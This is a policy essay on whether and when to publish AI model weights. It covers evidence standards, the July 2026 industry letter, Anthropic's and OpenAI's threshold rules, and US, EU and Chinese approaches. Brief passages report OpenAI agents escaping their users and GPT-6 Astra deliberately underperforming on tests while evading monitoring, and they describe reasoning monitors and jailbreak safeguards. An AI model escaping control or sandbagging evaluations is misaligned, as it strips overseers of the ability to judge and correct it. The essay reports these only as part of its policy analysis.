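Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in November 2023 that almost every open release up to then had been good for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He expects progress to come from practical experiments rather than a theoretical breakthrough, and many of those experiments require researchers to look inside a model or retrain it. He guessed that even the largest laboratories each had at most about 50 people working on alignment. Far more people worked on it at universities or as hobbyists, and they tried a wider variety of ideas than the laboratories, which tended to follow one another.

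Millidge asks what would have happened if nobody had published a large model after BERT, an early language model, in 2019. Researchers would have lost GPT-2 and Llama, along with almost all the recent work on how language models function internally. Outsiders would also have had little chance to experiment with training models on human feedback.

He replies to the worry that openness speeds up AI in general as well as safety research. He says companies can build most AI products through an API and have strong financial reasons to improve their models anyway. Alignment researchers usually need the weights, so closing models would slow them down more than it would slow companies.

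GPT-2 is a useful test of this argument. OpenAI's staged release delayed researchers' access to the full model by nine months, but they could then study it for years. Millidge's history is therefore strong evidence against closing models permanently and much weaker evidence against a short delay. The history also comes from a time when open models were less capable. Millidge didn't think any language model in 2023 threatened humanity, and he named two developments that would change his mind about openness. One was open models leading the frontier, which hasn't happened. The other was the open release of agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet on their own. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were closed, but their escape makes this second development easier to imagine.

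Researchers could get some of the same benefits without publication. Mowshowitz relays Neil Chowdhury's proposal to let them examine the inside of a closed model, but adds that developers shouldn't do this by sending out download links, as Meta did with its first Llama model, whose weights leaked. It is safer for researchers to work on the developer's own computers. However, the developer then chooses who gets access and what they may study, which is a poor arrangement for anyone who suspects the developer of hiding a problem.

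### Which of these harms can be undone

If a developer can repair the harm from withholding a model's weights by publishing them later, precaution gives the developer little reason to publish them now. But some harms from withholding weights remain after people get access.

| Harm of closure | Would later access undo it? | What could reduce it in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A model refuses to help defenders | No, if attackers do lasting damage before the defenders get help | Verified access, or an open model kept ready |
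| A company or government withdraws a model | Mostly, if the interruption is short | A second supplier or a downloaded backup |
| Outside safety research slows down | Partly, unless a dangerous system arrives before researchers catch up | Supervised access, and publication of older or smaller models |
| A few companies gain lasting power | Perhaps not, if they can then block competitors or regulation | Competition, public oversight, and open models not far behind |

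Most of these harms grow with time. Three months of closure will rarely give a company lasting power or ruin a field of research, but ten years might. An open release is irreversible from the first day. Precaution is therefore a much stronger argument for a short delay than for permanent closure, and the longer a model stays closed, the better the developer's reasons need to be.

The exception is an emergency, when even a day's delay can do permanent damage. But a company under attack needs a working tool quickly, and that tool doesn't have to be the most capable model.

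Of the harms closed models might cause, concentrated power is most like an open release, because it could become irreversible before anyone can prove it is a danger. A precautionary rule like the Rio Declaration's would stop a government from ignoring that risk merely because the evidence is incomplete. But the rule wouldn't require anyone to publish a dangerous model, because competition law or public oversight might reduce the risk at a lower cost.

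### How confident must the evidence be?

The AI Frontiers commentator wants the law to allow powerful open models by default. Governments should restrict one only if evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence shows that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce more cheaply. The commentator accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that others can also limit the damage. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. The commentator says we wouldn't restrict electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm, so we shouldn't restrict AI over unproven risks.

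In August 2025, the commentator wrote that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim is now hard to defend for cyberattacks, because Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have since shown how well models can build exploits. It is easier to defend for biology, because the laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit for novices.

The idea that governments should give a risk less weight when they are less confident in the estimate is also a problem. Suppose experts think a release has either a 0.1% or a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they have no idea which. The average is about 2.6%, which is above the 2% cut-off for waiting in the earlier two-period example without a rival. A regulator who discounted the risk because the experts were unsure would allow the release. The commentator could fairly reply that some minimum standard is necessary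 because people can invent frightening scenarios without limit. But that justifies asking for a credible route to the harm, which is a much weaker requirement than confidence that the harm will happen.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence but argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much of it before acting. New or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones. AI companies also control much of the information and can choose what to publish. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper therefore concludes that the first aim of AI policy should be to find and study the risks.

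The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to be suspicious of an industry that asks for proof while controlling access to the evidence. But it doesn't show that AI is as harmful as tobacco, and a company can ask for better evidence in good faith.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues take a position in between in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want evidence to guide policy and policy to produce more evidence, for instance through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers. This is closer to Casper and colleagues' position than the "evidence-based" label might suggest, because both groups would require companies to reveal information before anyone has proved that their models cause harm. Casper and colleagues are more worried that calls for evidence will become an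 excuse for delay.

Even the AI Frontiers commentator would accept mandatory outside tests before release, "if necessary". So all three positions allow a government to demand information without proof of harm. They differ mainly over whether a model should be published while its risks are unclear.

### A harm with no warning

An engineered pandemic is a hard test for each position because nobody can observe the harm before it happens, and researchers can't ethically start one to study it.

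Under openness by default, the outcome depends on what counts as confident evidence of danger. If only real attacks count, there would be no evidence until the pandemic began. If laboratory trials count, a government might learn enough beforehand, but a trial can take a year to run and publish, and the developer could release the weights in the meantime. A trial's result might also be as unclear as Hong and colleagues', which isn't such evidence, so the developer could still release the weights.

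Casper and colleagues would have the government look for the danger first, so that a lack of research isn't mistaken for evidence of safety. But this doesn't settle what to do if the results are unclear, and the proposals by Bommasani and colleagues leave the same question open. Monitoring after release is useful for fraud, where investigators can learn from the first thousand cases, but a society can't learn about pandemics that way.

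Both evidence-seeking positions therefore need a rule for the period before the evidence arrives. When the possible harm is catastrophic and the tests are likely to finish soon, the sensible rule is to keep the weights private until they do. The developer should supply the test results because only it has the model. It shouldn't have to prove the model perfectly safe, since Krueger himself says current tests can't show that. After the tests, whoever wants to keep the model closed should have to show that doing so would still prevent harm.

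The commentator's own argument also has to pass this test. Digital feudalism hasn't happened, and nobody has confident evidence that it will. Consistency, in Steel's sense, requires applying the same standard to both sides, so if low-confidence forecasts can't justify restricting a model, they can't easily justify publishing one either. Concentrated power is easier to study, though, because prices, market shares and the cost of switching suppliers should give some warning of it.

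Alexander thinks voters and governments resist preparing for disasters but respond strongly after the first small one. He concludes that people who worry about a risk should press for early action only if waiting for that first small disaster would be too late. He thinks it would be too late for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not for hacking, because people would notice large losses and governments would respond.

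He also expects a warning before AI makes bioterrorism catastrophic. He argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that an early attack that killed two people would make governments panic. He acknowledges the best counterargument, that such attacks are so rare that none might happen between the two stages.

That could easily be a problem. Suppose the interval lasts a year and attacks happen at random, once every two years on average. The chance of no attack during the interval is about 61%. If AI raised the average to two attacks a year, as Alexander thinks it might, the chance would fall to about 14%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a warning is far from certain.

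A warning is also less useful for open weights than Alexander suggests. If an attacker used a published model, the government could ban the next release, but it couldn't recall that model or any stronger one published since.

### The letter of July 2026

The dispute intensified sharply in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, companies opposed to restrictions published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google also signed, leaving Anthropic as the only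 frontier laboratory that had declined.

The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They argue against prohibition because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need something comparable. Hugging Face's investigation supports the claim about what defenders need. The companies also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The suspension of Fable 5 six weeks earlier is a good example of the risk of relying on a few models.

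On the burden of proof, the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for harms that start small, but it fails for the pandemic, just as a rule that counts only real attacks does. The letter also relies on the comparison with open-source software without answering the objections Seger and colleagues had raised to it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. He wanted tighter controls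 on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as a likely exception. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He wanted rigorous tests before release to settle such questions.

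Alexander found Amodei's position ambiguous. Amodei supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. A duty to test that applies equally to open and closed models could still keep many frontier models closed, as could the rule OpenAI proposed in 2024. Keeping them closed may be right if the danger is real.

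Alexander is neutral about open weights. He expects them to prove unsustainable eventually, but he thinks their defenders deserve a chance to show otherwise. He also thinks a campaign against them would fail and use up political influence that people worried about superintelligence will need later. His neutrality is largely a political judgement, so neither side can cite it as evidence about whether open models are safe.

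Mowshowitz argues more bluntly, under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", that anyone can remove the restrictions from a sufficiently capable open model. He allows that someone might still think the benefits are worth the danger. For hacking, he thinks the only realistic options are to fix enough software in time or accept the damage. GLM-5.3 came out within weeks and was an early test of that choice.

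Stephen Casper, one of the critics of evidence-based policy, is more hopeful. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he says some methods can meaningfully reduce the risks. He and Mowshowitz may disagree less than they seem to, since a method can reduce a risk without making a model safe. Casper also helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, which filtered dangerous biology out of small models' training data. If filtering works in large models, the claim that "nothing can fix this" will be too strong for biology, though probably not for hacking.

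Commercial interests don't separate the two sides neatly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed laboratories stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. Critics such as Sacks call this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. But Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many of the other signatories would benefit from cheaper AI. Mowshowitz describes this as an attempt to "commoditize" the companies' complements, which means making the products that customers need alongside the companies' own as cheap as possible. Signing also required little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

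These motives are a good reason to give little weight to a company's unsupported claim that openness is safer or more dangerous, but a weaker reason to dismiss claims that outsiders can check. For example, anyone can download Kimi K2.7 and see whether it finds the flaws in the Amazon report, if someone publishes it.

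## How do release rules change as the evidence changes?

A release rule written by a developer or a government has to cover models that nobody has tested yet. It should become stricter if those models turn out to be dangerous and looser if they don't. To judge whether a rule can do this, it helps to ask what tightens it, what loosens it, who decides, and what happens if a rival releases a similar model first.

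### Acting on what tests can't rule out

Several large AI companies base their rules on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger protections. Tests often give unclear results when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated a model as if it had reached a threshold when they couldn't rule out that it had.

Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the test can be wrong by up to 10 points. The developer has to protect every model that scores 50 or more. A model that scores 54 gets the protections, although it may well be harmless. If researchers improve the test so that it is wrong by at most 3 points, the cut-off rises to 57 and the same model no longer needs protection. The developer can relax its precautions because it knows more about the risk.

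A rule that applies whenever nobody can rule out harm fails Steel's tests, but the companies' rule is narrower. It concerns whether a model has a particular ability, and tests can show that a weak model is nowhere near having it, whereas nobody can rule out that a model will somehow contribute to a catastrophe. The response is also milder than a ban, because the developer of a closed model can usually add protections and release it anyway.

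### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had a doubt of this kind in May 2025, so it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It wasn't sure whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that had reached this threshold or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be far enough below it.

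Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had become somewhat better at tasks related to biological weapons but was still far enough below the threshold not to require these protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some of the outside experts who tried to misuse it found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved only modestly and didn't come near the threshold. The rule therefore distinguished between models instead of restricting every new one.

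The protections were meant to stop the model from giving long, detailed help with weapons. Classifiers checked requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and it could exempt vetted users who needed the material for legitimate work. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One control limited how fast data could leave its computers, which made it harder to copy files as large as the weights unnoticed.

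Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust these protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It doesn't appear to have done so, and it still describes the step as precautionary in a later account.

The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices but could not rule out a large one, so a reassuring conclusion would have been hard to reach. If the developer must rule out a risk before lifting protections, an unclear result keeps them in place.

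Time is another obstacle. Anthropic found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. By the time a company knows, it may well have released something more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic was trying to work out whether Opus 4.6 could help state weapons programmes, so it had little to gain by proving that Opus 4 had been harmless.

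### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

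On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls OpenAI then introduced internally, including isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and could trigger a response to interrupt risky activity. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

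By 1 September, OpenAI had reached a firmer conclusion. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

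This is strong evidence that Astra can do what the Critical level describes on some systems. But the first condition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI's published examples come from a few, so its final step was a judgement. That judgement mattered less because OpenAI had been applying stricter controls since early August. A developer that waited for certainty before tightening its controls would have had weaker controls on a Critical-level model during those weeks.

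OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general version refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also block harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

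OpenAI did relax one precaution on 28 August, when it restarted a large training run. After the Hugging Face incident, it had paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the run because it had put better safeguards in place, not because new evidence suggested that the models were less dangerous. Developers usually loosen restrictions on a closed model by adding better safeguards. This works much less well for open weights, because most safeguards aren't included in the download.

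Evidence that a model is harmless may also become harder to get. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But if a model can hide an ability, a low score is less reassuring. Although one successful attack is enough to show that a model is dangerous, a failed one may mean only that the testers, or the model, didn't try hard enough.

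### The same doubt about open weights

A "cannot rule out" rule is much less burdensome for the developer of a closed model than for the developer of an open-weight one. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic used some extra computing and blocked some requests unnecessarily. A developer publishing the weights couldn't rely on classifiers or account monitoring, so the same doubt would probably force it to delay or cancel the release.

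This makes the rule more burdensome to apply to open weights, but it also makes a wrong decision to release more dangerous. In the earlier two-period example, waiting lost little if the model was safe and prevented a large loss if it was dangerous. In a case like that, the developer should wait even if it has only a small doubt about the model's safety. If the model could do only moderate harm, or a similar one is already available, the developer should require stronger evidence of danger before withholding the weights.

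Companies can apply their thresholds to open-weight models if they test what an attacker could turn each model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If OpenAI's retrained copy had reached the High level, the company would have had few protections to add.

### A pause that depends on rivals

Companies can change release rules that they set themselves. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 forum post, points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy had no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The revision may have been sensible, but a promise about future models gives little assurance if the company can drop it before those models arrive.

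Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The pledge would have required it to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Under the new policy, according to Semafor's report that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was about developing and selling closed models, since Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, but the reasoning also applies to open releases.

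A pause prevents less harm if a rival is about to go ahead anyway, which is a reasonable argument for the change. In April 2025, OpenAI added a related provision to its framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

If every leading company has such a clause and three of them are a month apart, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three would prefer that everybody did. Companies are also most tempted to skimp on safety when the race is close, as Bostrom warned. A company's promise to pause would be more useful if it took effect whenever its rivals promised the same and outsiders could check.

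### Monitor now, restrict later

In 2024, the US government had to decide whether to restrict open weights by law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered three options in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, or only promoting openness. That July, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring, with no restrictions on the models then available.

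NTIA's reasons for opposing a ban were mostly about marginal risk. According to its *Public Safety*, no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet, and it was unclear how much open weights added to the danger of cyberattacks. NTIA accepted that nobody could feasibly reverse a release, but it didn't think this justified a ban without better evidence of added harm. It also worried that a ban would stop researchers from collecting that evidence.

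NTIA's *Recommendations* describes how the government could tighten the rules later. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs to watch, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses. They would test closed models partly because these show what open models will soon be able to do. The head start, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials would have to act during that time, because a restriction does little good once an open model has the ability.

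NTIA also warned against relying on a model's size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. A rule that covered only models with tens of billions of parameters would have included the Llama 2 model but not the Llama 3 model that beat it.

This is a sensible form of precaution if the government does the preparation. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. President Trump then revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety in January 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found that by mid-2025 the United States had voluntary guidance but no enforceable rules specifically for open weights.

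The government has since done some of the monitoring, for example through CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3. But as far as is publicly known, it hasn't said what result would make it restrict an open model, or how. GLM-5.3's weights came out about twenty weeks after Mythos Preview. A government that starts to discuss its response only when a closed model crosses some threshold is unlikely to finish in that time.

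### American rules and Chinese models

GLM-5.3 also came from a Chinese company, so an American ban on publishing weights wouldn't have stopped its release. NTIA had recognised that restrictions would depend on agreement with other countries.

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. The ban could protect those companies from a model with hidden flaws, but as Amodei argued, it wouldn't stop criminals from using the models.

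The government's most dramatic intervention that summer was against closed models. Its order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and relied on export controls, which NTIA had mentioned as a possible legal basis for restricting weights. American officials showed that they can tighten and loosen restrictions within weeks, but they hadn't said beforehand what evidence would make them do either. In practice, publication remained the default for open weights.

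### Precaution in the European code

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers of those models have to assess and reduce the risk whether or not they publish the weights.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment.

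The practical effect is modest. Signatories should consider how quickly people are adopting AI models and how quickly the models are improving when they look for possible risks. The passage contains no instruction to withhold a model, and it is in the introduction rather than among the commitments. It is closest to the weak precaution of the Rio Declaration, since it stops a developer from ignoring a risk merely because the data are incomplete.

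Under another, more demanding passage in the introduction, developers should use state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, so a developer that wants to do less has to justify it. The code balances this with a principle of proportionality, under which the amount of scrutiny should match the risk.

Under the commitments, developers define levels of risk, decide which risks are acceptable, and estimate when their next model will exceed the highest level they have reached. They must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, before a significant update. They must review their whole approach every year, or sooner if, for example, a safeguard stops working well or a similar model causes a serious incident. Developers make these judgements, and the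 EU's AI Office checks whether they have complied.

Repeated reviews are a good way to manage a closed model, but a developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model if a review six months later finds a serious danger. It can only warn people, so the assessment before release matters most. Özcan and colleagues report that the code steers open-weight developers towards this early assessment by emphasising safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who build on the model.

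### Openness and control in China

China's government hasn't published a threshold at which it would stop an open release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers took the first part as a promise to keep releasing models openly, but China's main regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis.

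Webster is confident that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It must therefore have considered the risks of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models have brought Chinese companies attention and users abroad, and they put pressure on American companies' prices.

Webster thinks it entirely possible that officials would change their minds and act if cyberattacks using open models threatened Chinese interests. He doubts that they fear dissidents with AI models, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the most capable models need expensive hardware. He was writing in mid-August, shortly before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after its two-week delay. Officials evidently let that release go ahead, although we can't tell whether they had weighed the model's hacking ability or hadn't reacted yet.

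If China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, closed models would probably gain a larger lead over open ones, and a long delay in release by an American developer would protect people for longer.

### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose a system in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. They describe several kinds of access:

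- For most models, anybody can download the weights.
- If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable for science, only researchers who have proved their identity and credentials can download it.
- Other researchers can experiment with a restricted model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the weights.
- If no form of release is safe enough, the developer keeps the model to itself.

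Letting approved researchers download the weights is riskier than letting them work in a sandbox. Özcan and colleagues take as a model medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers. But a single careless or dishonest researcher can put downloaded weights on the internet, turning a restricted release into an accidental open one. Meta's first Llama model leaked this way. A leak becomes more likely as more researchers have copies. If each of 200 researchers has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will. A sandbox avoids this problem, though it limits what researchers can do.

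Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government safety institutes, which would set them with experts in fields such as biology. They want the institutes of different countries to agree. Better safeguards for published weights could allow developers to move a model to a more open tier. Governments can also reduce the harm a given model can do by preparing society for misuse, for instance through tighter oversight of laboratory supplies.

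The proposal depends on international agreement because one developer's tiers don't restrain other developers. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 with DeepSeek's publication of a model that scored higher on a general index of ability. They concede that such an index doesn't measure how much a model helps with weapons. Even so, if one company withholds a dangerous ability and another publishes it, the first company's tiers only delay access to that ability.

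### Borrowing from software security

An older forum post, *Thoughts on open source AI*, focuses on the defences around a model rather than on the model itself, as *Beyond the Binary* does. The post borrows from the practice of security researchers, who tell the people affected by a flaw first, give them time to fix it, and then publish the details. When Google showed how to break SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, it allowed 90 days for fixes.

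A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would follow similar steps. Evaluators would first look for serious new harms the model makes possible, using everything its future users would have, including the ability to retrain it and access to the best closed model. They would report their findings, and the developer would work with others on defences. If the model was good at writing personalised scam emails, for example, somebody might build a free tool that reliably detects them. Once the defences were ready, the developer could publish the weights.

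Unlike most of the others, the proposal has a clear trigger for loosening release rules. A model that is too dangerous to publish today can become safe to publish because the world has changed. The post's example is GPT-5, whose weights might no longer be a catastrophic risk in 2100, when people might be colonising Mars with the help of a superintelligence.

But the developer can't set a deadline, so if the defence takes ten years, the weights stay private for ten years. The companies that need to improve their defences have little reason to hurry, so the post suggests fining those that delay. It leaves open who would evaluate the model and who would certify that society was ready. One commenter predicted that the rule would amount to a ban, because the list of possible new harms is endless and nobody would have a reason to sign the certificate.

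The post partly concedes this. If models become dangerous soon and defences come slowly, its proposal is "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If dangers come slowly or are easy to fix, the proposal means little more than testing a model before publishing it. The post treats this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about which future is more likely can still accept the same rule.

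Its more serious weakness is that evaluators may miss something. A model that is harmless at release could become dangerous a few months later if somebody combines it with a better closed model. The author was only about 50% in favour of the proposal, mainly because of doubts about evaluation.

Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start, resembled the middle of this process. It also shows why a rule with no stated deadline may still have one in practice. Suppose software makers had needed a year to prepare, and a developer with a model like Mythos Preview had promised to wait for them. GLM-5.3 would have appeared 20 weeks into the wait. For the remaining 32 weeks, the developer would have withheld an ability to build exploits that attackers could mostly get elsewhere.

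### Four questions for each rule

| Rule | What tightens it | What loosens it | Who judges | If a rival releases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as used for Opus 4 | Tests can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Later tests show that it is | Anthropic | Nothing in the Opus 4 decision; since February 2026, no pause without a significant lead |
| OpenAI's, as used for Astra | OpenAI can't rule out the Critical level | Better safeguards | OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements |
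| NTIA's plan of 2024 | Warning signs pass set thresholds, and risks substantially outweigh benefits | New evidence about risks or benefits | The US government | Restrictions lose much of their effect |
| The EU code | An assessment finds an unacceptable risk | Safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level | The developer, with checks by the AI Office | The developer can consider what other models do |
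| *Beyond the Binary* | A model exceeds a safety institute's threshold | Better safeguards or a better-prepared society | Safety institutes and developers | Depends on common international standards |
| Disclosure before release | Evaluators find a serious new harm | Defences are ready | Undecided | The rival may be liable, but the first developer still has to wait |

Release rules are mostly easier to tighten than to loosen. A frightening test result gets immediate attention and somebody has to respond to it, but nobody at Anthropic had a deadline for deciding whether Opus 4 still needed its protections. A company may also see little reason to pay for a study that could, at best, allow it to remove a safeguard most customers never notice. People who want to use the weights would benefit from such a study, but they can't do it without access to the model.

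It is harder to decide how a release rule should treat competitors' releases. If the rule lets a developer match whatever its competitors have published, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone, and each release raises the baseline for the next. But under a rule that ignores competitors, careful developers may give up the benefits of openness long after withholding their models has stopped protecting anyone.

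A narrower version of matching would avoid some of this. A developer could publish only capabilities that tests showed were equivalent to those a rival had already made freely available. Under this rule, the release of GLM-5.3 might justify publishing another model that builds exploits about as well, but not one that is much better at carrying out whole attacks.
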